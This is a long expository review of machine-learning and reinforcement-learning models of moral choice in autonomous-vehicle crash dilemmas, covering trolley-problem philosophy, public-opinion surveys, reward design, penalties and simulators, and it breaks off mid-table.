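# Machine-learning models of moral choice in autonomous vehicle dilemmas, and the problem of cultural variation in values

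## Crash dilemmas, learning agents and what the models are for

In a crash dilemma, every manoeuvre available to an autonomous vehicle harms someone, and who is harmed depends on the manoeuvre. For about ten years computer scientists have written programs that choose between manoeuvres in imagined crash dilemmas. They have trained some of them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns which ones bring the highest numerical reward. The reward represents a moral preference, for instance that fewer people should die.

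Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, describes an automated car crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can swerve left off the bridge, which spares the bus but guarantees a severe crash for the car's occupants. It can hit the bus head-on, a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right. Nobody is hurt if the bus corrects its course, but the bus has drifted so far that this is unlikely, and otherwise both vehicles crash severely. Better sensors would not remove such cases. A car waiting at a red light, with queued traffic on every side and a distracted truck driver coming up behind, cannot escape however good its software is. A human driver would react on the spot, but an automated car follows logic that a programmer wrote months or years earlier.

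Goodall's simplest version of that logic is a sum. For each path X, the program multiplies the severity s of every possible outcome x by its probability, and adds up the results:

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

It then takes the path with the lowest total. In an invented example, a severe crash scores 10 for each vehicle involved and a moderate one scores 6, and the bus has a 0.9 probability of staying in the wrong lane. Leaving the bridge scores 10, the head-on crash 12, and squeezing past 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the car drives off the bridge. If harm to the car's own occupants counts double, the totals become 20, 18 and 27, and the car hits the bus. This ethical choice about weighting changes the car's path even though the situation on the road is the same. Probabilities are hard to estimate, but Goodall considers the severity function the morally difficult part. His chapter *Machine Ethics and Automated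 Vehicles* (2014) extends the point to ordinary driving, where even simple manoeuvres distribute risk between the car and everyone around it.

### From a runaway tram to a public survey

The philosophical model for these cases is older than the technology. *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) compares two choices that each trade one life for five. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. In the second, rioters hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime. The judge does not know who did it, but could save the hostages by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot wanted to know why most people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, but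 are appalled at the idea of the frame-up.

One answer is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm one foresees, even when aiming at the same harm would be wrong. The driver does not need the man on the track to die, and it would be better if he escaped, but the judge needs his victim dead. Foot had once found this conclusive, but by 1967 she preferred another explanation, that people have negative duties not to injure others and positive duties to help them, and that the negative duties are generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should do the least injury he can, whereas the judge would have to injure someone in order to help others.

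Thomson (1985) found a gap in Foot's account in *The Trolley Problem*, which replaces the driver with a bystander who can throw a switch. If the bystander does nothing, she lets five people die but kills nobody, so on Foot's account she should leave the switch alone. Thomson thought she was permitted to throw it. Yet a surgeon may not cut up a healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs, and he too would be killing one person instead of letting five die. Thomson called the challenge of explaining this difference the trolley problem. Philosophers still disagree about it, and Thomson later changed her mind about the bystander.

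Research on crash dilemmas adopted the tram case but mostly dropped the judge and surgeon cases. This is a loss, because the puzzle came from comparing the cases, which all involve the same numbers of deaths but draw different verdicts. A program given only the number of deaths cannot distinguish them.

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) was an early study of public opinion on crash dilemmas involving autonomous vehicles. It reports six online surveys of US residents, run between June and November 2015. In the first, with 182 participants, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In a second survey, of 451 participants, average approval of sacrificing the passenger was 23% when it would save one pedestrian, and rose with the number of lives saved.

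The researchers then asked 259 people to picture themselves in the car with a family member and rate how likely they were to buy it, on a scale of 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised casualties, and would therefore sacrifice the two of them. Among 393 participants in the last survey, the median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for a car that the government required to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because people want others to drive the car that minimises casualties but want the protective one for themselves. They warn that a law requiring cars to minimise casualties could lead to more deaths overall if it delays a technology that prevents accidents in other ways.

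The exact medians deserve little weight, because the participants were paid online volunteers in one country stating intentions about a product almost nobody had used, and the scenarios left out all uncertainty about who would die. The split between approving and buying is harder to dismiss, since it appeared again when a further 267 participants divided 100 points between rival algorithms. This is a problem for anyone who wants to train a car on "what people prefer", because questions about approval, purchase and support for a law produced three different answers. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) notes that the Moral Machine, a later online experiment that collected 40 million crash decisions across 233 countries and territories, also found substantial variation between cultures.

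### Ethics as a cost and ethics as a rule

Two moral theories dominate the models. Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, the family of views in which the rightness of an action depends on its results. It holds that the right action is the one with the best overall result for everyone affected. Modellers usually simplify this to choosing the manoeuvre that injures or kills the fewest people. Deontological ethics, associated above all with Immanuel Kant, holds that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the better result. Modellers turn it into rules, such as a ban on swerving into a bystander.

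Control engineers had tools corresponding to consequentialism and deontology before they took any interest in ethics. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) match consequentialism to a cost function, a quantity the controller minimizes, and deontology to a constraint, a limit the controller may not cross. In normal driving the two don't conflict. The car avoids every collision, keeps to its side of the double yellow line, and picks the smoothest of the remaining paths. In a dilemma, no path satisfies all the constraints. The car still has to do something, so engineers usually turn each constraint into a very high cost and let the program break the one with the lowest cost, which means the rules stop being absolute in the situations where they matter most.

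In reinforcement learning, whoever sets the rewards and penalties settles the moral conflict in advance. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) gives the example of an agent that could push one person off a bridge to save several others from drowning. Whether it pushes depends entirely on whether the penalty for pushing outweighs the reward for rescuing.

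The translation can also misrepresent the theory. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 crash scenarios with three possible manoeuvres (stay on course, swerve left or swerve right), trained an agent on 160 of them and tested it on the other 40. Their "Kantian" answer is to stay on course in all 200, which they defend by Kant's principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means. Thomson considered testing whether a rescue treats the victim as a means by asking if it would still work had the victim vanished beforehand. The surgeon's rescue would fail without the victim's organs, but a swerving car's would still work because it needs only the empty road. Thomson eventually thought this test too simple, but Mbrice and colleagues still need more argument than they supply to show that Kant's principle requires a car never to swerve.

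### A learning agent in miniature

*Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) made an early case for applying reinforcement learning to moral problems. One of its toy examples, Cake or Death, is small enough to work by hand. An agent does not know whether the ethical thing is to bake people cakes or to kill them, and gives each possibility a probability of one half. It can bake a cake for one person, kill three people, or ask a companion which is right. The example is deliberately silly, which helps because common sense cannot make up for a badly chosen number.

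The *state* is the situation the agent is in. For a car, it would include speed, positions and numbers of people. Here the two starting states are "cake" (baking is ethical) and "death" (killing is ethical), and the agent cannot see which one holds until it asks. The *actions* are bake, kill and ask. The *reward function* scores each action, giving 1 for baking in the cake state, 3 for killing in the death state and 0 for anything else. Baking or killing ends the episode, while asking reveals the state and lets the agent act afterwards. A *policy* is the rule the agent follows, such as "kill at once" or "ask, then do whatever the companion says is right".

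Rewards can arrive late, so the agent needs an exchange rate between now and later. This is the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward one step away counts γ times its face value, a reward two steps away γ² times, and so on. The value of an action, written *Q(s,a)*, is then the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from there on. For Cake or Death, with an agent that acts on the answer after asking, the values are these:

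| Action | Q in the cake state | Q in the death state | Average at 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then act | γ | 3γ | 2γ |

Abel and colleagues leave out discounting in this example, which is equivalent to setting γ to 1. Asking is then worth 2 and is the best option, which is a sensible result. If γ falls below 0.75, however, killing three people immediately has a higher value than asking first. The reward function also has no penalty for killing when killing is wrong. Adding a penalty of 3 would lower the average value of "kill" from 1.5 to 0. The agent's moral choice can therefore depend on a seemingly technical setting or a reward left at zero.

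Abel and colleagues could calculate all this because they knew how their small world worked. A reinforcement-learning agent usually does not know in advance where its actions lead. It acts, observes the reward, adjusts its estimates and tries again, many thousands of times, until it settles on a policy. For crash dilemmas, this training has to happen in simulation. The agent that Mbrice and colleagues built went through two million training steps. Each of its scenarios ends after a single choice, so discounting has no effect and all the moral considerations have to be built into the reward.

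### Three uses of a model

Researchers build these models for different purposes, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Some models are meant to describe how people choose. Such a model is tested on how well it predicts choices it has not seen before, and a good one will reproduce people's selfishness and confusion along with their principles. Goodall warned in 2014 that a driver may push a neighbouring car into oncoming traffic to save himself, and that a program trained on recorded driving could learn to do the same. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), a study of people driving a virtual car, also offers "guidelines" for automated vehicles in its full title, though describing how people choose is different from recommending how vehicles should.

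Other models are meant to control a vehicle. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, computed a policy that controls a car's speed according to how likely a pedestrian is to cross, and ran it in real time on an experimental car on a closed course. Such a model has to work with the data from the car's sensors. Gerdes and Thornton point out that a laser scanner gives a much poorer picture of a street than human eyes do, and that software still misidentifies some objects. A model that needs to know each pedestrian's age may therefore be useless on a road, even if it performs very well on survey data.

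The remaining use is to find out what a moral theory implies once someone has made it exact. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, suggest that philosophers could test ethical frameworks in simulation this way. They set aside the question of whose values an agent should have, which is reasonable for this purpose because an unwelcome result is as informative as any other.

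Success in one of these uses does not imply success in the others. A model that always minimised casualties would follow utilitarianism faithfully but would be a poor guide to which cars people buy. The results of Mbrice and colleagues show how much the judgement of a model depends on the measure used. They scored their utilitarian agent by how often it chose the manoeuvre with the fewest casualties. It peaked at 90.3% when trained directly on a reward for that goal, but scored 42.5% when trained with human feedback. The second version failed as a utilitarian, but Mbrice and colleagues interpreted it as having faithfully learned its human raters' preference for self-sacrifice. The evidence for this descriptive claim is weak. There were only two raters. The agent also never swerved left, although that was the correct move in half of the scenarios, and this looks more like a training fault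 than a moral preference.

Two objections apply to all of these models. First, moral values vary between cultures in ways that are hard to capture, so a single model fitted to everyone's choices may not represent anyone's. Second, even a model that perfectly reproduces people's choices between imagined victims, or exactly follows a moral theory, may mislead engineers and regulators about what a vehicle should do.

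## How a crash dilemma is turned into a decision problem

Before anyone can write a reward for a crash dilemma, someone has to describe the crash in a form that a learning program can use, usually a Markov decision process. This has the same states, actions, rewards and discount factor as Cake or Death, plus transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. An episode is one run from a starting state to a stopping point.

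Goodall's narrow bridge fits this form easily. The state contains the positions and speeds of the car and the bus, and the number of people in each. The car's three possible paths are the actions, the chance that the bus stays in the wrong lane is one of the transition probabilities, and the episode ends when the vehicles crash or pass each other. Under the Markov condition, what happens next may depend only on the present state and action. If it matters morally that the car was speeding, or that the bus driver caused the emergency, the modeller has to include that fact in the state, because the agent has no other record of the past.

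### Grids, lists of numbers and driving simulators

The same goes for facts about people. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, the agent on the bridge could navigate with a state that held only its own position. For it to learn from rewards that it should rescue people and not push them, the state must also include each person's condition. Otherwise, a river with someone drowning and an empty river produce the same state, and the agent cannot learn to treat them differently under any reward function.

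Grid worlds are the simplest setting. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) supplies 98 of them, modelled on trolley problems. In one, the agent is a robot that stands near a lever and has to reach a green square while a trolley approaches. If it does nothing, five people die. Throwing the lever sends the trolley towards two people instead, and pushing a bystander onto the main track kills only the bystander. The agent receives each figure's position, its kind (human, animal or robot), whether it has been harmed and how many figures are on its square, plus the settings of the levers and rails. It can move in four directions, stay put, or "interact", which throws an adjacent lever or shoves an adjacent figure one square away. By default, the agent loses 1 point per time step, gains 100 for reaching the goal and loses 100 for getting hurt. *MoralityGym* scores moral violations separately,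 so an agent can do its task well and still behave badly.

To kill one person and save five, the agent has to walk to the bystander and then push, because none of its six actions is "kill one to save five". Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* that philosophers' theories usually rank whole ways the world could turn out, while a learning agent picks one small action after another. Someone therefore has to decide where in the sequence the wrong lies. Rosen and colleagues let the designer attach a norm to an action (do not push), to an outcome (nobody should be harmed) or to the causal link between them. These options, which are more than most crash models offer, make it possible to express the difference between pushing and switching.

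Mbrice and colleagues instead represent each scenario as a row of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, its passengers, its lane position, the relative speed of the obstacle and the number of pedestrians in each of three directions. Their network scores five actions, but they block braking and accelerating by adding −1,000,000,000 to those two scores before the agent chooses. They justify this by saying that the module takes over only when braking cannot prevent a collision.

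Nothing moves in this setting, and the number of people injured if the car goes in a given direction equals the number of pedestrians there. The input therefore already contains the casualties of every manoeuvre, and the utilitarian answer is the manoeuvre with the smallest of three numbers. A few lines of ordinary code could find it, so the agent's peak of 90.3% is weak evidence that it could handle a crash.

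Driving simulators are the most elaborate setting. CARLA, an open-source urban driving simulator, provides three-dimensional streets, vehicle physics and simulated sensors. A connected program can receive camera images, or a simplified picture with road, vehicles and pedestrians already labelled, along with speed, location and the force of any collision. Mbrice and colleagues matched their features to CARLA's variables but used the simulator only for an illustration.

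*TrolleyMod v1.0* (2019) was an early attempt to build trolley-type tests into CARLA. A volunteer sits in the virtual driver's seat of a car that accelerates by itself, and can only swerve left or right. There are one or more victims on each side of the road, and the designer can add invisible barriers so that the car has to hit somebody or something. The software stores each pedestrian's age, gender, group size and traits such as pregnancy or disability. When the car hits an intended victim, the software records the hit and moves on to the next scenario. If the car hits anything else, the software resets the car's heading and waits for a valid hit.

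TrolleyMod's developers criticise the Moral Machine for depicting dilemmas too simply. Their own platform shows streets in much more detail, but the choice it offers is just as simple. The volunteer cannot brake, and barriers block the gap that a real driver would look for first. The platform has an interface for learning agents, but in 2019 its developers were still planning to connect it to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

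| | Grid world (Rosen and colleagues) | Feature list (Mbrice and colleagues) | Simulator (*TrolleyMod v1.0*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Positions, kinds and numbers of figures; levers and rails | 40 numbers, including pedestrians in each direction | A rendered street; for a program, CARLA's sensor data |
| Actions | Move, wait, interact | Stay on course, swerve left, swerve right | Swerve left, swerve right |
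| Source of harm | Rules of the grid | The count for the chosen direction | A simulated collision |
| End of episode | Goal, fatal harm to the agent or time limit | One choice | Collision with an intended victim |

The last row matters because the model leaves out any harm that occurs after the episode ends. In TrolleyMod, a car that hits one pedestrian and would have gone on to hit another is counted as hitting only one.

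CARLA can be used without any of this. *Addressing crash-imminent situations caused by human driven vehicle errors* (2021) also uses CARLA for emergencies, but its controller predicts how the scene will develop, tests possible trajectories against that prediction and picks one that avoids the crash, so it does not need to rank victims.

### One decision or a sequence of them

Computer scientists call a problem that ends after a single choice a contextual bandit, after the slot machines known as "one-armed bandits". A gambler reads a sign above a row of machines, pulls one lever and collects whatever it pays, and the pull does not affect the next sign. Mbrice and colleagues use this term for their benchmark. They say they kept an algorithm made for longer tasks because they eventually want decisions that unfold over time.

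In a bandit, the value of an action is just the average reward it brings:

Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a)]

When an action has later consequences, a second term appears:

Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a) + γ · Q(s′,a′)]

E stands for the average over what might happen, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. The second term accounts for which dilemmas the agent runs into later. In a sequential problem, the agent's driving partly determines which crashes occur, whereas in a bandit the designer decides this. Ecoffet and Lehman note that proposals in moral philosophy rarely take the agent's influence into account.

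Speed shows how much can depend on the missing term. A car braking from speed v with constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/2a. Under hard braking on a dry road (8 m/s²), that is about 12 m from 50 km/h and 4 m from 30 km/h. A half-second delay before the brakes act adds about 7 m at 50 km/h and 4 m at 30 km/h.

Suppose three people step out 10 m ahead while another person stands at the roadside. With that half-second delay, the faster car reaches the three at about 43 km/h even if it brakes as hard as it can, so it faces a choice about whether to swerve into the bystander. The slower car stops after about 8.5 m and faces no such choice. A one-step model begins at the dilemma, so it cannot reward the slower car for having avoided it.

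A real collision illustrates the same point. On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, apparently without doing much harm. According to College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School* (2026), a blog post by a writer who visited the site, the car had braked from 17 mph to 6 mph on a street where the limit was 15 mph with children present. For a given deceleration and distance, the drop in the square of the speed is fixed. Here it was 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than 15² = 225, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car travelling at the limit before it reached the child, assuming the child was in the same spot. The speeds are second-hand, but nobody had to choose between victims, and the collision may not have happened if the car had been travelling 2 mph slower.

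A sequential model also has to penalize the time lost by driving slowly everywhere. Suppose a car is approaching a parked van at 50 km/h, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that people step out and leave it only bad options, the best of which carries a penalty of 10 points. The expected penalty for keeping its speed is 0.01 points. Covering the 100 m past the van at 30 km/h takes 4.8 seconds longer and, in this example, removes the danger. The agent should slow down if its reward function deducts less than 0.01 points for those 4.8 seconds.

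The discount factor now matters as well. Mbrice and colleagues set it to 0.99, which was harmless in the bandit. In an agent that acts ten times a second, the same setting would shrink harm five seconds away to about 60% of its value, and slowing down would be worth only about 0.006 points. The car would therefore accept more risk to the people behind the van.

How hard to brake can be a moral choice too. In a line of traffic, a car may hit the vehicle ahead if it brakes gently, but leave the vehicle behind too little room to stop if it brakes hard. A model can represent this dilemma only if it includes braking as an option. In *How to Brake?*, Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025) train an agent to choose an emergency braking profile that reduces total harm across three vehicles, using messages sent between them. They found the agent more reliable when combined with an earlier control method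 than alone.

The design of a sequential model can also create dilemmas. In the driving task of *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), the agent drives faster than all the other traffic on a multi-lane road and has to avoid both cars and motionless cats. Some collisions are unavoidable because it sees only a limited distance ahead. But the agent can only change lanes or go straight, so at least some of these collisions are unavoidable only because the model doesn't let it slow down.

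### Perception, injury and other people

All of these models give the agent facts that a vehicle would have to estimate. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that an automated car is more likely to use a *partially observable* Markov decision process. The car never receives the true state, because its sensors have limited range, objects block its view, and the scene changes while it processes the data. So it maintains a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible states, and updates it with each observation. For example, it might estimate that there are probably three pedestrians on the left, but perhaps two and a litter bin. A policy trained on exact counts does not specify how sure the car should be before it steers towards the litter bin. *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) tries to examine the moral decisions of an entire simulated vehicle instead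 of an isolated decision module, so errors in these estimates could at least appear in the results.

Counting people in the path also ignores how badly a collision would hurt them. Suppose that a car braking in a straight line would hit three people at 20 km/h, while a swerving car would hit one person at 45 km/h, because cornering tyres have less grip left for braking. If each person's risk of death is 2% at the lower speed and 10% at the higher (invented figures), the expected number of deaths is 0.06 for going straight and 0.10 for swerving. A model that only counts people would choose the swerve. Goodall's sum could represent this case, since it multiplies severity by probability, but the feature list of Mbrice and colleagues includes neither.

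People also react, so the bus driver on Goodall's bridge may correct his course, and a pedestrian may jump back or freeze. Beard, in *The problem with the trolley problem*, observes that a trolley runs on rails, so its driver knows whom he will hit, whereas a car must keep predicting how others will respond. Other road users must also predict what the car will do. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), a vehicle that took account of everyone's risk drove conservatively when they could not easily do so. Crash dilemmas usually reduce a pedestrian to a number attached to a direction, which leaves out how the pedestrian might react to the car.

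### Do vehicles ever face these dilemmas?

Some critics think these omissions make the whole exercise irrelevant to real cars, but the philosophers among them mostly make a narrower claim. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, accept that collisions will sometimes be unavoidable and that somebody has to program a response. They object to the analogy with the trolley problem because programmers decide in advance, for many possible accidents, under uncertainty, and with moral and legal responsibility that the thought experiment sets aside. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, adds that the assumptions of trolley cases are in tension, since the car must have too little control to avoid a crash but enough to choose whom it hits. TrolleyMod resolves this tension with automatic acceleration and invisible walls, which lends his point some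 support.

Roff argues that a trolley case involves one decision at one moment with a known result, whereas a car makes a stream of decisions with uncertain results. This is a good argument against one-step models with certain outcomes. But dilemmas can still arise in a sequential model, because a car can reach a state in which every action endangers someone, even if its estimate of that state is uncertain.

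Engineers have mostly said that they design cars to stay out of such states. In 2016, Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* reported this view from Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Alphabet's research company X, who had yet to encounter one of these problems. In August 2026, *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, a report on the French motoring site Caradisiac, gave a similar view from David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo. He calls the dilemma a myth because an autonomous car should in theory never get into a situation where it cannot prevent the accident. The report sounds doubtful, with reason, since this describes a design goal and the Santa Monica taxi did hit a child.

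Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) criticized an interview at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in which Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, was asked whether society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi. The question was about how much risk the public will tolerate from a whole fleet, but Streetsblog USA treated her response as a readiness to pull the trolley lever. Public tolerance of risk is important, but it involves no choice between two victims in the road, so the exchange is not evidence of how often cars face one.

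Trent Victor, then Volvo's senior technical leader for crash avoidance, made the engineers' case in IBTimes UK's *Self-driving cars to affect UK motor insurance industry, warns Volvo chief*. He claimed that a self-driving car would spot a conflict early and slow down or change lanes, and that if it still could not prevent the crash, it would only have time to brake in a straight line. If he is right, models that forbid braking and offer a choice of swerves leave out the one manoeuvre the car would make. Even so, braking in a straight line is a policy. The car hits whoever is in front because a manufacturer decided that it would not swerve.

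Ordinary driving already distributes risk, as Goodall noted, and this is a stronger defence of ethical modelling than the claim that dilemmas will happen occasionally. A car overtaking a cyclist can leave the cyclist more room by moving closer to oncoming traffic, which puts its own passengers and the oncoming driver at greater risk. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) argues that motion planning always distributes risk, at least implicitly, and can leave weaker road users with the higher risks. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* compared planners that minimise risk from different people's points of view. The planner that balanced everyone's risk lowered total risk the most, but put the automated vehicle itself at slightly higher risk. Researchers have also trained learning agents on risk in everyday traffic, for instance in *Learning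 to Drive Ethically* (2025).

This reply shows that trade-offs between people are routine, and that a manufacturer cannot avoid them by calling the trolley problem a myth. But it doesn't justify modelling a crash as a one-step dilemma. Himmelreich uses everyday driving to argue that researchers should spend *less* time on trolley cases, and the evidence about risk comes from planners with continuous control of speed and position, which the one-step models leave out.

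Stylised cases still have a more modest use. Roff reports the philosopher Patrick Lin's defence that they isolate particular assumptions, such as whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. That fits the use of models to find out what a moral theory implies, where treating outcomes as certain is a useful simplification. Roff replies that a learning car would need hundreds or thousands of training episodes on such cases, with someone specifying the right response beforehand, and that "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help".

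## Rewards written by hand

In most models of crash dilemmas, the designer supplies the right answer by writing the reward function. The usual form is Goodall's sum with a moral weight added for each person:

R(a) = −Σ w · p · h

For each person at risk from an action a, w is the moral weight of harm to that person, p is the probability that a collision will harm them, and h is the severity of the harm. The minus sign means that the action with the least weighted harm has the highest reward.

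### Moral weights as exchange rates

Suppose a pedestrian has stepped into the road. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.9 probability of hitting her, with a severity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 (unhurt) to 1 (dead), so her expected harm is 0.45. If the car swerves, it has a 0.3 probability of hitting a barrier, with a severity of 0.6 for its passenger, so the passenger's expected harm is 0.18. Staying scores −0.45 times the pedestrian's weight, and swerving scores −0.18 times the passenger's weight. The car swerves only if the passenger's weight is less than 0.45/0.18 = 2.5 times the pedestrian's.

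With equal weights, the car swerves. If the passenger counts three times as much as the pedestrian, the car stays in its lane and probably hits the pedestrian. Weights of 10 and 30 would produce the same choice as 1 and 3, because only the ratio matters. The ratio sets how much harm to one person the car will accept to spare another. A designer who leaves out the weights is still counting everyone equally, and leaving cyclists out of the sum gives them a weight of zero.

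The severity scale also sets exchange rates between harms. If a serious injury scores 0.5 and a death scores 1, two serious injuries count as much as one death. A helmet also lowers h, so a car that minimises harm and has to hit one of two motorcyclists will hit the one wearing a helmet. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, take this case from Goodall and point out that such a policy would discourage riders from wearing helmets. Hitting the rider without a helmet instead would look like a punishment for breaking the law.

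### Penalties, constraints and priorities

A designer may want a rule, such as "never swerve into a bystander", instead of a trade-off. The easiest way to encode it is a large penalty. Suppose the agent loses 100 points for swerving into someone and 20 points for every death. If n people are in its path and would all die, it loses 20n points by staying on course. If it swerves and kills one bystander, it loses 100 + 20 = 120. The two losses are equal when n is six, and the agent swerves when n is seven or more.

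The threshold also depends on the probability of death. If each person hit has a one-in-two chance of dying, the expected penalty is 10n for staying and 110 for swerving, so the agent holds its course until there are twelve people ahead. A designer who picked 100 because it looked large probably didn't intend a threshold of either seven or twelve.

A penalty larger than any harm possible in the scene makes the rule effectively absolute. If there are never more than 50 people in the car's path, 1,000 points is enough. But the same penalty applies in ordinary traffic, where even a 1-in-10,000 chance of hitting someone carries an expected penalty of 0.1 points, which may be more than the agent gets for moving. Vakili, Mashadi and Amirkhani (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, warn that overly strict ethical penalties can make a vehicle so cautious that it disrupts traffic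 or endangers other people.

*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) combines hard constraints, which remove forbidden actions, with penalties in one agent. If the agent picks an action that breaks a mandatory safety or legal rule, the program substitutes the nearest permitted action. The agent can break social norms, which the program learns from records of human behaviour, but doing so lowers its "reputation", a number between 0 and 1. A low reputation shrinks the agent's gains and can double its losses until enough good behaviour raises it again.

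In the grid-world example, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 100 for reaching the goal, and a social norm says to keep off the lawn. A short cut across the lawn is worth about 86 points if reputation recovers in four steps. If recovery takes five steps, the agent reaches the goal with its reputation at 0.26, so it collects only 26 of the 100 points and the short cut is worth about 15. The setting for how fast reputation recovers therefore strongly affects how much moral weight the norm carries.

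A ban on hitting anyone leaves no permitted manoeuvre in a crash dilemma. Because all driving carries some risk, the designer must also choose the probability of collision above which the ban applies.

Strict priority orderings, which engineers call lexicographic, rank the harms instead. The program minimises the harm at the top of the list and uses the next one only to break ties. *Learning to Drive Ethically* describes an earlier controller that ranks road users and reduces their collision risks in that order. If the pedestrian in the first example ranked above the passenger, the car would swerve to lower the pedestrian's expected harm by 0.001, even if this raised the passenger's from 0.18 to 0.9. Few people hold a view that extreme, so a designer will usually want a threshold below which the higher-ranked harm no longer takes priority.

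Designers can also cap the total harm expected over a whole trip and let the agent pursue its ordinary goals within that limit.

| Method | What the designer sets | When the agent may break the rule | Effect in a crash dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Points lost per breach | When the breach avoids a larger loss | The agent picks the cheapest breach |
| Limit on expected harm | The highest acceptable total | Whenever the expected total stays within the limit | The limit does not say whom to hit |
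| Hard constraint | The forbidden actions and a risk threshold | Never | There may be no permitted action left |
| Priority ordering | The ranking and what counts as a tie | When a higher-ranked rule requires it | The top-ranked person is safest, whatever the cost to others |

### Ethics shaping

Nobody can write a penalty for everything a decent driver avoids. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, from 2017, was an early attempt to get around this. Its designers assumed that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are trying to do. They therefore let the engineer write a reward for the task alone, and added a correction H based on records of ordinary human behaviour:

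- H = −c₁ · D if the agent takes an action more often than people do, and people almost never take it
- H = +c₂ · D if the agent takes an action less often than people do, and people usually take it
- H = 0 otherwise

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the agent's choices in a given situation differ from people's. The designer sets c₁, c₂ and the cut-offs for "almost never" and "usually".

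In one experiment, a robot crosses a ten-by-ten grid to fetch milk. Sixteen babies are in the room, five of them crying, but they don't affect the task reward. With the correction, the robot learned to avoid the quiet babies and comfort the crying ones, and it learned the task about as fast as before. In the driving task with injured cats, the corrected agent hit far fewer cats, with no significant change in collisions with other cars. In another task, it rescued more elderly people with dementia who were stranded in traffic, but scored slightly lower on driving.

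The "human" behaviour was synthetic, however. The designers generated it with random walks that followed rules they had written. In the cat task, the simulated drivers gave avoiding cats priority over avoiding collisions with other cars. The reward function subtracted 20 points for a car crash but had no term for cats, so anyone who read only the reward function would have missed this priority.

The experiments show that a correction of this kind can add a missing norm to a task, but its use in a crash dilemma is more doubtful. The method penalises actions that people almost never take. Records of ordinary driving contain very few emergencies, so it could penalise an emergency swerve that was the right thing to do.

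### Moral theories for unavoidable crashes

Other designers have separated moral choice from ordinary driving. *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (de Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that drives with a conventional reward until every available action leads to a collision, then switches to one of three moral policies. The program has a model of the road, so it can calculate the best action directly instead of learning by trial.

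De Moura and his colleagues set the weights for ordinary driving by trial and error, so that the car would reach its goal along the planned path. They made the penalties for endangering other road users about ten times larger than those for traffic offences, so that the car would not trade one for the other. The larger penalties did not always prevent a crash. In one simulation the car planned four moves ahead, did not predict a collision, kept off the pavement as the traffic rules required, and crashed. With the same penalties but planning five moves ahead, it accelerated and avoided the crash by driving onto the pavement.

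In a dilemma, the program measures harm to a road user as the change in their velocity multiplied by a constant for physical vulnerability. The utilitarian policy minimises the sum of expected harms. The contractarian policy, based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls, starts from the action that spreads harm most evenly, then reduces the largest individual harm as long as nobody else's increases. The egalitarian policy also adds up the harms, but gives them more weight the more unequal they are.

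The test scene has two pedestrians stepping into the road and an oncoming car directly ahead. All three policies hit a pedestrian, but they choose different manoeuvres with different expected harms:

| Policy | Manoeuvre | Own car | Oncoming car | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Brake and steer hard | 0.36 | 0.69 | 3.90 | 0 | 3.1 m/s |
| Contractarian | Hold speed and steer hard | 0.38 | 0.73 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 4.0 m/s |
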